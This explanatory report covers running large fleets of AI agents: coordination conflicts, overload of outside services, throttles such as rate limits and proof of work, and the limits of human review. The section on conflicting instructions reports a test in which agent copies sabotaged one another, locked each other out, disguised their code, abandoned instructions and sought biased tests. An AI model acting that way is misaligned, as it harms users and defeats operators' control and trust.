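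Telling the agents to form teams, assigning them roles or putting one in charge made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high share of merged work is a sign of coordination, not quality.

Dividing work among agents in advance is an alternative to resolving conflicts later. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem, in which each agent gets a separate part of the code and the parts are merged in dependency order. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes shared task records that help prevent two agents from picking the same job. Both approaches depend on knowing roughly which files each task will touch, which is often unclear until an agent has started.

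### When the instructions themselves conflict

None of these remedies helps if two agents have goals that can't both be met. Anthropic tested this situation by having three copies of the same model rewrite one program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

Agents running on every model soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage those agents. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic says it had seen similar behaviour in real use.

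The outcome depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. More capable models weren't always gentler, since Mythos agents often locked the others out before reaching a truce.

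A truce between agents may not give users what they asked for. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their instructions. One agent, whose language was Rust, had looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

A lock would only decide which agent rewrote the program first, and a queue would let all three rewrite it in turn. The retailer has to find conflicts like this in the agents' instructions, for example by listing every setting and record that more than one group of copies can change and naming one group as the owner of each. Copies also shouldn't have administrator rights, which the agents in Anthropic's test used to lock one another out. The retailer can look for unforeseen conflicts by checking for values that keep changing back. If an order has switched from one parcel to two and back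 twice in an hour, the system should freeze it and ask a person which instruction to follow.

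## Finding out when agent traffic will overload a service

The retailer's copies also use other companies' services. For example, when a customer asks about a parcel, a copy looks it up in the courier's tracking system. The courier doesn't control the copies and may not know they exist, but it has to keep the system working for everyone.

### How a queue builds up

Suppose the tracking system runs on a server that can handle 100 requests a second. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the simplest standard model of a queue gives the average response time in seconds:

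1 / (100 − requests per second)

| Requests a second | Average response time | Average number of requests in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 seconds | 19 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |
| 101 | Keeps rising | Grows by about 60 a minute |

On a server that can answer 100 requests a second, raising traffic from 90 requests a second to 99, a 10% increase, makes responses ten times as slow because random arrivals bunch together. At 50 requests a second the server soon catches up after a bunch, but at 99 it has almost no spare capacity to do so. At 101 it receives more than it can answer, which engineers call saturation, and the backlog grows for as long as the traffic lasts.

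A short overload can delay requests long after traffic falls. If a server that can handle 100 requests a second receives 150 a second for ten minutes, it builds up a backlog of 30,000. Clearing that backlog takes another 50 minutes if traffic then falls to 90 a second, and more than eight hours if it falls only to 99. Retries from waiting programs would delay the recovery further.

A service near its limit can also become overloaded without any extra traffic. On 6 August 2026, some services at GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, had little spare capacity. A routine software installation briefly took some capacity out of use, and the rest couldn't carry the load. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes, partly because a bug left machines retrying jobs that were no longer valid, according to GitHub's availability report for August (GitHub, 2026). The courier would have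 the same problem at 90 requests a second if maintenance removed an eighth of its capacity.

### Why agents send so many requests

Agents can overload a service partly because each may make many more requests than a person would for the same task. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, company researcher Sandi Besen estimates that a research agent makes about 20 searches for one question. Suppose a courier's server can handle 100 requests a second, and 20 customers a second look up a parcel with one request each. If five of those customers start using agents that make 20 requests each, the total rises to 115 requests a second and overloads the server, although the number of customers hasn't changed.

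Agents also poll, which means repeatedly checking whether something has changed. If 3,000 copies are waiting for news of a parcel and each checks every 30 seconds, they send 100 requests a second even if no parcel moves. A person would get bored and stop after a few checks, but an agent doesn't get bored, and once it has written a small program to do the polling, each request costs its operator almost nothing.

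Programs in Anthropic's job-queue experiment polled 30 times a second. Four programs polling at that rate would saturate the courier's server. The run with millions of requests averaged about 20,500 for each job the system accepted.

Polling like this doesn't help the group, since the system can only accept so many jobs, but each agent has a reason to do it. If a free slot goes to the next request that arrives, a program that asks 30 times a second beats one that asks once a second about 97% of the time. The slower program then has to speed up, and once both ask 30 times a second, their chances are equal again and the traffic is 30 times what it would be if both asked once a second.

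Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says this would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how cooperative the model is. A simpler option is for the courier to tell each client when to expect news, or send a message when a parcel moves, which would remove most of the reason to poll. The experiment shows what agents can do when they have no way to coordinate, but not how often this happens to real services, many of which already offer such notifications.

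*Shared schedules.* If the retailer's copies spread 6,000 parcel checks over an hour, the courier receives fewer than two requests a second. If the copies send them all at 9:00, the server needs a minute to answer, and other customers have to wait. The hourly count would be the same in both cases, so the courier has to count requests by the second.

tianpan.co's *Agent Fleet Concurrency*, a practitioner's blog post, describes 11 agents that started in the same second, three of which failed before their first tool call returned. It argues that staggering the starts isn't enough, because copies of one model take about as long over each step and so fall back into line. That seems plausible when they all wait for one slow service that then releases them together. Otherwise, small differences in timing should spread them out. The post offers an anecdote and no data, but the courier could check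 for itself by looking for spikes at regular intervals.

When a service is limited by its staff rather than its servers, requests that take little effort to send can overwhelm the staff. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collects 84 potential cases.

### How much web traffic is automated

Websites have coped with automated visitors for decades, and several companies publish estimates of how many there are. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, and from the security firms Thales and HUMAN Security. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports an estimate from 51Degrees, which sells software that identifies visitors' devices.

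| Company | What it counted | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages | 57.5% from bots |
| Thales | Web traffic | 53% from bots |
| 51Degrees | Web traffic | 13% from AI bots |
| HUMAN Security | Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms | Up 7,851% in a year |

All four companies sell products for identifying or managing visitors, so they gain when website owners worry about bots. Their figures also measure different things. Cloudflare's sample peaks at more than 129 million requests a second, according to its review of 2025, but covers only sites that use its network. Thales thinks bots overtook people in 2023, while Cloudflare says this happened in June 2026.

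Much of that disagreement could come from detection errors. If half of all requests came from people and a detector mistook a tenth of those for bots, it would report a bot share of 55%. Rynne Whitnah of IBM doubts that bots overtook people only recently, because search engines and scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) have made many requests for years. She also thinks Google lowers the count of human visits by serving stored copies of pages.

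The headline share counts requests, not visitors. In the courier's example, the quarter of customers who used agents would send 87% of the requests. The share also includes many bots that aren't agents. PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026) puts crawlers that collect training data for AI models at 50.6% "of the total" in Cloudflare's June figures, and search crawlers at 10.7%. Together they exceed the 57.4% it gives for all bots, so they are probably shares of some part of the bot traffic. Even so, crawlers that only read pages seem to make up much of the bot traffic.

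HUMAN Security's figure means that traffic from agents that act on websites grew about 80-fold, but it is hard to estimate load from that without a starting amount. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic in the same report. The vendors' figures are reasonable evidence that automated traffic is large and growing, but they are a poor basis for deciding how many servers the courier needs.

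### Crawlers and agents at Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has measured the load on its own servers. It has some interest in the subject too, because it sells high-volume access to its data, but it doesn't sell bot detection. According to its slides, *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, bots made 35% of page views in 2025 but caused 65% of the most expensive traffic. Bots therefore caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic per page view as people did. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps ready in data centres near them. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres.

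In April 2025 The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, republished a report by Wikimedia's engineers that bandwidth for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs gathering images for AI models. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of one of his debates, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Wikimedia builds its systems to handle surges like that, but these programs had already used some of the spare capacity.

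Wikimedia's counts are uncertain as well. In May and June 2025, Wikimedia recorded unusually many human readers, but after improving its detection it concluded that many of them were bots built to look human, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*.

The load has continued. Jonathan Tweed, a product manager at the foundation, called it "unsustainable" in March 2026. *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) reports that about 33% of requests to the foundation's APIs, the interfaces that programs use, came from clients that didn't identify themselves.

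That October the foundation said agents it linked to OpenAI had made millions of API requests and crawled millions of pages. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the statement, says the agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikimedia's database of facts. The foundation thinks these queries may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. The headline of Europa Press' *Wikimedia denuncia actividad no autorizada de agentes de OpenAI* (2026) goes further than the statement by treating the outage as part of the agents' activity. Half a million queries spread evenly over a month would be one every five seconds, so they would strain the service only if they were unusually demanding or came in bursts.

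Smaller organisations report similar trouble with crawlers. In a 2025 survey of online cultural collections, *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, 39 of 43 respondents had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. According to the paper, the survey "almost certainly" has a strong response bias because people with bot problems were more likely to reply.

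### Agents at GitHub

GitHub is the clearest case of a platform linking its capacity problems to agents. In October 2025 it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to design for 30 times its existing scale. *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) gives the main reason as a rapid change in how people build software, with agents doing more of the work. GitHub's availability report for May (GitHub, 2026) attributes its traffic growth "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic development.

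GitHub sells coding agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise their popularity, and too much demand is a flattering explanation for an outage. Its other figures do support the claim. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents opened 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in September, about six times as many as in March, and that their share rose from 17% to more than 40%. By those figures, agents accounted for over half of the growth in pull requests. Pull request counts don't measure load directly, since one pull request can set off many automated tests and another almost none.

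On 17 August, traffic reached a new peak and a component in one of GitHub's data centres failed to scale with it. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) describes how login failures spread to other services and a retry loop in client software slowed the recovery. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub points to growth in commits (saved changes to code), from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion, but accepts that it should have added capacity sooner. It doesn't blame agents for the outage itself. It seems likely that agents caused much of the growth and that GitHub's planning failed to keep up.

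Other overloads at GitHub had different causes. GitHub attributed an overload of its search service on 27 April to a likely botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In February, two popular applications released versions that accidentally made more than ten times as many read requests as before. According to GitHub's *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues*, the increase went unnoticed while users gradually updated. On Monday 9 February it coincided with the weekly traffic peak and the release of a new AI model, and together they overloaded the database that handles logins.

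### Telling the visitors apart

A service that treats all three kinds of visitor alike will either let attackers through or turn customers away. The table lists typical signs of each, though none is conclusive.

| Visitor | What it requests | When the service refuses | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious bot | Whatever is costly or valuable, often from many addresses | Changes its address or disguise | Nobody |
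| Careless crawler | Every page, including those nobody reads | Often tries again at once | Sometimes a company named in the request |
| Agent acting for a customer | That customer's own orders or files | Waits, or reports the problem to the customer | The account holder |

Detecting whether a visitor is human is becoming less reliable. Osmonbekov notes that agents using an ordinary browser routinely get past filters, and cites research at the University of Bamberg in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7–15% of real traffic. If the courier had 1,000,000 genuine visits a day, 70,000 to 150,000 of them would be obstructed. Blocking all automated traffic would also shut out the retailer's copies, which are asking about parcels the retailer has paid to send.

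It usually makes more sense to ask who is responsible for a visitor. Since March 2026, Wikimedia has introduced low limits for anonymous requests and higher ones for clients that identify themselves, and it exempts bots approved by its volunteers. A name in a request is easy to fake, so a login or access key is better evidence. The courier could give the retailer a key and require every copy to use it. Separating signed-in visitors from anonymous ones also helps protect them. GitHub (2026) reports that a spike in December 2025, mostly in search requests, did not affect signed-in traffic.

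Knowing who owns an agent doesn't show whether its conduct is acceptable. Some of the agents that Wikimedia linked to OpenAI tried and failed to use Wikimedia's public note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites. They belonged neither to an ordinary attacker nor to a customer of the service. GitHub's February overload came from applications its customers were using, and GitHub lacked switches precise enough to block only the extra requests. The courier should record how many requests each account and application makes and how much computing those requests use, so it can find one misbehaving program among thousands of good ones.

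### Estimating when the limit will come

The courier needs to know its capacity, its busiest second and how quickly traffic is growing. Capacity depends on what visitors ask for. If a parcel lookup takes 10 milliseconds and a search of a customer's whole delivery history takes 100, the server can handle 100 lookups a second. If one in ten requests from agents is a history search, the average request takes 19 milliseconds and capacity falls to about 53 requests a second. A load test should replay the mix of requests that agents actually send.

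GitHub's commits roughly doubled in the four months to August. If the courier's peak traffic grew that fast from 50 requests a second, it would reach 90 in about three and a half months and 100 about 18 days later. Customers would notice little even at 90, because the average response would still take only a tenth of a second. An alarm based on complaints would leave little time to buy servers, so the courier should set one to go off when perhaps 60 or 70% of capacity is in use.

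Growth can also speed up. GitHub's trend from April to August pointed to about 4 billion commits a month in October, but Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, published late that month, reports 7.4 billion. The two figures may not be counted the same way, but if they are, a sensible forecast was too low by a factor of nearly two within two months.

Trends are even less useful when a few customers send most of the traffic. If the retailer expanded from 1,000 copies to 10,000 over a weekend, its requests could rise tenfold by Monday, and the courier could not have predicted this from its records. The courier can ask its largest customers to give notice before they expand a fleet and to say how many requests each copy makes per task. For customers who don't give notice, it will need to limit how many requests each account can send.

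## Choosing throttles: rate limits, quotas, prices and proof of work

A throttle is any limit on how much automated action gets through. The courier has four main options. A rate limit caps how fast a customer can send requests, and a quota caps how many it can send in a day or a month. A price makes the customer pay for each request. Proof of work makes the client's computer solve a small puzzle before the server answers.

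### Rate limits

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Each customer has an imaginary bucket of tokens, and each request uses one. The bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full, and the server refuses requests while it is empty. If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r tokens a second, the most requests a customer can send in t seconds is:

B + r × t

Suppose the courier gives each customer a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at three a second. A customer who hasn't sent anything for a while can send 100 requests at once and then three a second, for a total of 10,900 in the first hour.

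The refill rate limits the long-run load, and the bucket size limits how large a burst can be. Twenty such customers can send at most 60 requests a second over the long run, which is within the courier's server capacity of 100. But if they all empty their buckets at 9:00 and keep sending as fast as the buckets refill, the server starts with a backlog of 2,000 requests and needs 50 seconds to clear it. Requests that take more computing should use more tokens. A search of a customer's whole delivery history, for example, should use ten times as many as a parcel lookup.

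A rate limit on each copy does not cap the fleet's total traffic. If the courier allowed every copy one request a second, the retailer's 10,000 copies could send 10,000 a second, 100 times what the server can answer. Duke University Libraries ask crawlers to wait at least ten seconds between requests, but 10,000 copies each following that rule would still send 1,000 a second. The courier could allow each copy one request every 200 seconds, but then customers would wait minutes for an answer, and the retailer could still double its traffic by starting another 10,000 copies.

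A single limit on the retailer's account avoids both problems. The retailer makes about 6,000 parcel checks an hour, fewer than two a second, so a limit of three a second is enough if the copies share it. The retailer can do this by sending every request through one program that holds the bucket. That program has to check for a token and take it in a single step, or two copies could both use the last token.

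Refusing a request also takes computing. In *terms.txt*, Chowdhury (2026) measured a prototype access system and found that refusing a request took less computing than serving it, but at fleet scale the refusals add up. If a refusal takes a tenth of a millisecond, a hundredth of the time a parcel lookup takes, then 10,000 refusals a second would keep the courier's server fully occupied. It is safer to refuse requests on a separate machine in front of the server, and to tell the client how long to wait before trying again.

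### Limits need identities

The courier can limit the retailer's account because every copy uses the retailer's access key. A public website can often identify visitors only by IP address, the number assigned to their internet connection.

The University of North Carolina libraries tried limiting requests by IP address in late 2024. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes hundreds of thousands of clients that each sent about ten requests a minute for a few minutes. The libraries allowed 80 requests in five minutes, and later 60, but new bots soon arrived that sent requests slightly more slowly. On 4 December the catalogue received 648,861 requests from 22,861 addresses, or about 28 from each. A limit low enough to stop that traffic would also block many people searching for books.

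The libraries had more success when they looked at what visitors asked for. Many of the bots combined a dozen or more search filters, which people rarely do and which slows the search. After the libraries began to ban addresses that used too many filters, weekly requests fell from 3.6 million to 0.67 million. Only one user reported a problem with the rule in five months. The rule was enough by itself for nearly a month, until the crawlers switched to fewer filters and more addresses. The libraries eventually added an automatic browser check from Cloudflare for their most demanding searches.

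A service can also limit all anonymous visitors as a group. If the courier allowed ten requests a minute from each unknown address, 600 addresses could fill its server. If it let all anonymous visitors share 30 requests a second and kept the other 70 for account holders, bots without accounts could never take more than 30, however many addresses they used. Genuine anonymous visitors would have to compete with the bots for that share.

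Agents visit many sites where their operators have no account. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way for agents to identify themselves to these sites. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address. The site fetches the published key, checks the signature, and can then limit or block that operator's requests.

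A valid signature proves only that someone with the operator's secret key signed the message. It doesn't show who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator can abandon its web address and set up another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. A site should therefore give a new signed identity no higher a limit than an anonymous visitor gets, and raise it as the operator builds up a good record.

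The simplest signatures cover the name of the site but not the particular request, so anyone who intercepts a signed request can reuse its signature on that site until it expires. Someone could use up the retailer's allowance this way, unless the courier accepted each signature only once.

One signature can also represent many people, so if a site set a single limit for all of an AI company's agents, one customer's runaway agent could use up everyone's share. Chowdhury proposes adding a token that identifies each user by a pseudonym, which would let the site count users separately without learning who they are.

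Adoption is still at an early stage. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI among the companies that sign agents' requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among those that check the signatures, but describes the method as "still niche on the open web". Google signs only some of its bot traffic, according to NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*. The IETF's working group adopted the draft only in September 2026. A site can't yet treat a missing signature as suspicious, because people's browsers and most agents don't sign their requests.

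Limits on each person would be harder to escape than limits on each address. *Clear Human Web* (2026) reports that challenges meant to keep programs out are "broadly ineffective" against agents and challenge-solving services, and proposes that every visitor prove that a real person is behind the browser. To enforce a limit per person, the scheme would need digital identity wallets that restrict how many pseudonyms each person can have, and such wallets are not yet available.

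### Quotas

A quota limits the total over a longer period. Duke's libraries, for example, temporarily block an account that downloads more than 500 megabytes of licensed material in half an hour. A quota doesn't limit the peak rate, so if the retailer had a quota of 200,000 requests a day and no rate limit, it could send them all at 9:00 and keep the courier's server busy for 33 minutes.

Quotas also determine who gets capacity when there isn't enough. Suppose four customers want a total of 150 requests a second, and the server can answer 100. The courier could cut everyone by the same proportion. Or it could offer equal shares and divide whatever a customer doesn't use among those who want more, which engineers call max-min fairness.

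| Customer | Requests wanted per second | Same proportional cut | Equal shares, with unused capacity passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6.7 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 13.3 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 26.7 | 35 |
| D | 80 | 53.3 | 35 |

Proportional cuts reward customers who ask for more. If D's agents polled twice as often, D would get about 70 requests a second instead of 53, and the others would get less. With equal shares, D would gain nothing by polling faster, so the courier would avoid the kind of race that developed in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. But equal shares are only fair if each customer has one account. If D opened four accounts, each asking for 20 requests a second, it would get 60 in total, and B and C would get 15 each.

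The courier can give a larger share to customers who may deserve it because they pay more or serve more people. It can also set quotas that add up to more than its system can handle, since most customers won't use their whole quota at the same time. That is riskier with agents, because a storm could send every retailer's agents to the tracking system in the same hour.

When the retailer's quota runs out, all 10,000 copies lose access at once, so the quota becomes a common cause of failure. Some copies may have recalled a parcel but not yet arranged its return. Others may look for another way to finish, such as reading the courier's public web pages, which the quota doesn't cover.

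The retailer can avoid most of the half-finished work by not starting new tasks when the quota is nearly used up. If each task needs four requests to the courier and the copies are halfway through on average, they need about 20,000 more requests to finish. With a quota of 200,000, the retailer should start no new tasks once a tenth is left, or slightly earlier to leave some requests for undoing failed tasks. The courier can help by including the remaining quota in each reply.

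### Prices

Charging per request lets customers decide which requests are worth making. At a tenth of a cent each, the retailer's 144,000 daily parcel checks would cost $144. If 3,000 copies polled every 30 seconds, the bill would be $8,640 a day, and the retailer would have a good reason to use notifications instead. The 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's experiment would have cost $2,400, or about $20 for each job the system accepted.

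A price per request doesn't deter someone who gains more from each request than they pay for it. A fraudster who gets one $60 refund for every 10,000 requests earns 0.6 cents per request on average, so a fee of 0.1 cents per request wouldn't stop the fraud.

The best-known attempt to charge automated visitors is Cloudflare's pay per crawl, which began as a private trial in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system in which the site's owner sets a price per request. A crawler that requests a page without offering to pay gets the standard web reply 402, "payment required", along with the price. It can then repeat the request and agree to pay. A crawler can also state the most it will pay in its first request, and if the site's price is lower, it pays only that price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site's owner.

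Crawlers have to sign their requests, because otherwise anyone could run up charges in another company's name. If a crawler has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare, charging it has the same effect as blocking it.

Fees for agents have developed similarly. In Chowdhury's example of a site's terms, agents pay one cent for each premium article, and companies that train models pay 0.2 cents for each ordinary one. Cloudflare has proposed letting agents pay later instead of with each request. Crawlers in its trial already pay one combined bill at the end of each day.

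A price is a weaker throttle when it is billed daily. If a bug made the retailer's fleet send 10,000 requests a second, it would run up charges of $10 a second, or $36,000 an hour. The courier's server would be overloaded the whole time, and the retailer might not find out until the bill arrived. A spending limit would prevent this, but it is a quota in dollars rather than a price.

There is little evidence that charging reduces traffic. Decodo cites a Cloudflare figure of more than a billion "payment required" replies a day, but these are demands for payment, and such a high number could mean that many crawlers keep requesting pages without paying. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but don't compare crawler traffic before and after sites began to charge. TollBit's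 *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* reports detecting over 22 billion visits by AI scrapers in the first half of 2026, but not how many paid. Decodo, Cloudflare and TollBit all have a commercial interest in the subject.

Nobody knows what crawler operators are willing to pay. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026), a study of how to set prices for a German technology site, had to assume a median of two cents a visit because most publishers have no sales data. A site that charges may also disappear from AI answers, and according to Search Engine Journal, no public study has measured how much visibility such sites lose.

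The Next Web (2026) reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare began to move from pay per crawl to "pay per use", which pays publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. This may be fairer to publishers, but it is a worse throttle, because an operator whose crawler fetches the same page 100 times and uses it once pays for one use. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed. A charge for each request would discourage that waste.

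### Proof of work

Proof of work requires the client to use computing time for each request, so the client doesn't need an account. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it as a defence against junk email. The sender would do a calculation for every message, which would hardly affect someone who sent ten a day but would slow down someone who sent millions.

Their scheme relied on a central authority. Adam Back later invented Hashcash, which doesn't need one. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits (the hash) that nobody can predict without running the function. The sender combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and keeps changing the number until the hash begins with at least d binary zeros. This takes 2^d attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer with a single calculation.

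In 2004 Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that an ordinary computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists. If spammers bought their own computers, each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds to make most spam unprofitable. That would limit a machine to 2,000 emails a day. If spammers' computers were four times as fast as other people's, an ordinary computer could send only about eight times its average.

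But spammers could also use hijacked computers to solve the puzzles. If they had a million of them, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email. An ordinary computer could then send only about four times the average number of emails.

Some people send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the two limits would stop 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending their usual daily mail. Since many people turn on their computers just before they send email, the researchers also checked hourly sending, and found that the limits would inconvenience 5% and 13% of customers.

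Back (2004) replied that these calculations ignored schemes that require proof of work only for the first email to a new contact. If three of a person's 60 daily emails went to new contacts, the limit of 250 puzzles a day would be more than 80 times what that person needed, instead of about four times. Laurie (2004) answered that he and Clayton had wanted to test proof of work by itself, and that such additions bring "lots of complications". One is that the recipient must reliably recognise existing contacts, so identity matters again.

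The courier would face the same objection, because its heaviest legitimate user, the retailer, would have to solve far more puzzles than any ordinary visitor. The courier could exempt the retailer only if it could recognise the retailer's requests, and then it could simply use a rate limit.

### What a puzzle costs a crawler

If a puzzle takes one second, a million requests take a million seconds, or about 278 hours, on one processor core. At 3.6 cents an hour per core, a plausible price for rented computing, that costs $10. A fee of a tenth of a cent per request would cost $1,000. The puzzle would have to take 100 seconds to cost as much.

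Real puzzles are even cheaper for a crawler. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) estimates that a dedicated program can try about 50 million hashes a second, while JavaScript in a web browser manages about half a million. A puzzle that takes a visitor's browser one second would take a crawler running such a program a hundredth of a second, and solving a million of them would cost about ten cents.

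Anubis, a free program that many sites have used against AI crawlers since 2025, works this way. By default, its puzzle takes about 65,000 attempts, and solving it once gives access to the site for a week. Ormandy took the program's 11,508 GitHub stars as a rough count of the sites that use it, and calculated in *Anubis* that one small, free cloud server could solve the puzzles for all of them in about six minutes.

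Visitors bear more of the burden. Zakaria estimates that they wait one to five seconds, including the time to load the page. The wait is longer on weak devices, and people whose browsers don't run JavaScript can't get in at all. Ten million puzzles a day, at two seconds each, would add up to about 230 years of waiting per year.

Anubis does reduce traffic, though. Duke's library catalogue normally receives about one request a second from people, and it stopped working when bots pushed the total above 40. After Duke began to install Anubis in June 2025, its sites responded much faster. In a reply to *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, staff of two Finnish academic publishing platforms report a 60–70% fall in traffic.

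Duke's explanation is that bots tend not to run JavaScript. If so, Anubis works mainly because simple crawlers can't attempt the puzzle, and the amount of computing it requires matters little. That protection disappears when crawlers adapt. In August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts software projects, said that AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles, according to a statement that the forum user Pro reposted in *Codeberg*. Agents that use an ordinary browser can run JavaScript anyway. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that Anubis's documentation treats proof of work as an addition to stronger ways of identifying bots.

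A better puzzle can narrow the gap between crawlers and visitors. In September 2026 Iaso, who wrote Anubis, announced an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processing (*It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*). Memory speeds vary less between computers than processor speeds do, and Laurie and Clayton cite a puzzle of this type on which the fastest machines were only four times as fast as the slowest. At that ratio, a puzzle that took a visitor one second would still cost a crawler only about $2.50 per million requests.

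Another idea is to make the agent's language model do the work. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes word puzzles that take several steps of reasoning, so that a model has to generate a lot of text. Solving a puzzle cost up to 9.2 times as much as creating it, a much smaller gap than in the default Anubis puzzle, which takes about 65,000 hashes to solve and one to check. An agent using a browser solved the word puzzles in two to five minutes, while people took 11 minutes and solved only some. Such puzzles could therefore suit a service that only programs use, but not one with human visitors.

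### Comparing the four

The table compares the four throttles for the courier. The costs are for an attacker who wants to make a million requests.

| Throttle | Attacker's cost | Burden on ordinary users | Needs identity? | In a sudden surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit per account | The cost of extra accounts, which may be nothing | None below the limit | Yes | Refuses the excess once the bucket is empty |
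| Daily quota per account | The cost of extra accounts | None until it runs out, then work stops | Yes | Does nothing until the quota is used up |
| Price of a tenth of a cent | $1,000 | Small fees and a payment account | Yes | Lets everything through and bills for it |
| One-second proof of work | $10, or about ten cents if one second is the time in a browser | A wait on each visit, longer on phones | No | Slows each processor but doesn't cap the total |

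If the bug made each of the retailer's 10,000 copies send a request every second, the rate limit would let through 100 requests and then three a second. The quota would let through 200,000 requests in 20 seconds. The price would let everything through. If the copies shared 500 processor cores, the one-second puzzle would let through 500 requests a second, five times what the server can answer.

Proof of work works better if the server can raise the difficulty. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes how a server can protect itself by setting aside resources only after it has checked the solution to a puzzle. A five-second puzzle would limit the retailer's 500 cores to 100 requests a second, but every other visitor would have to solve it too, and on a phone it could take minutes.

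The courier should therefore start with a rate limit on each account, the only one of the four throttles that would have contained the bug, and add a quota to control the total. A price makes sense for heavy users who already have an account. Proof of work is most useful for anonymous visitors, who have no account to limit, when the server is close to its limit. The courier can switch it off when traffic falls.

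All of these settings depend on how much work a request creates for the courier. A claim for a lost parcel might take the server ten milliseconds and a member of staff 15 minutes. At three claims a second, the retailer's fleet would stay within its rate limit but create 45 hours of staff work every minute.

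## Keeping human review from being swamped

The courier's staffing problem also arises inside the retailer, whenever its managers want people to check what the fleet does. Suppose a rule flags 1% of actions for a person to approve, and each takes two minutes to judge:

1,000,000 actions × 1% × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or 333 hours a day

That is full-time work for about 42 reviewers, or 58 to cover weekends as well, even if nobody takes a break. The work would also be dull. If the rule caught all ten of the fleet's daily errors, the other 9,990 flagged actions would be fine. Each reviewer would judge about 240 actions a day and see a serious error roughly once every four days.

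A retailer that could afford only five reviewers could check 1,200 actions a day, or 0.12% of the total. Whether that is enough depends on how carefully the reviewers work and which actions they see.

### What reviewers do when the requests keep coming

The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, many of which ask the developer's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

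Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the failures, because testers missed about five in six even early in a session. A classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

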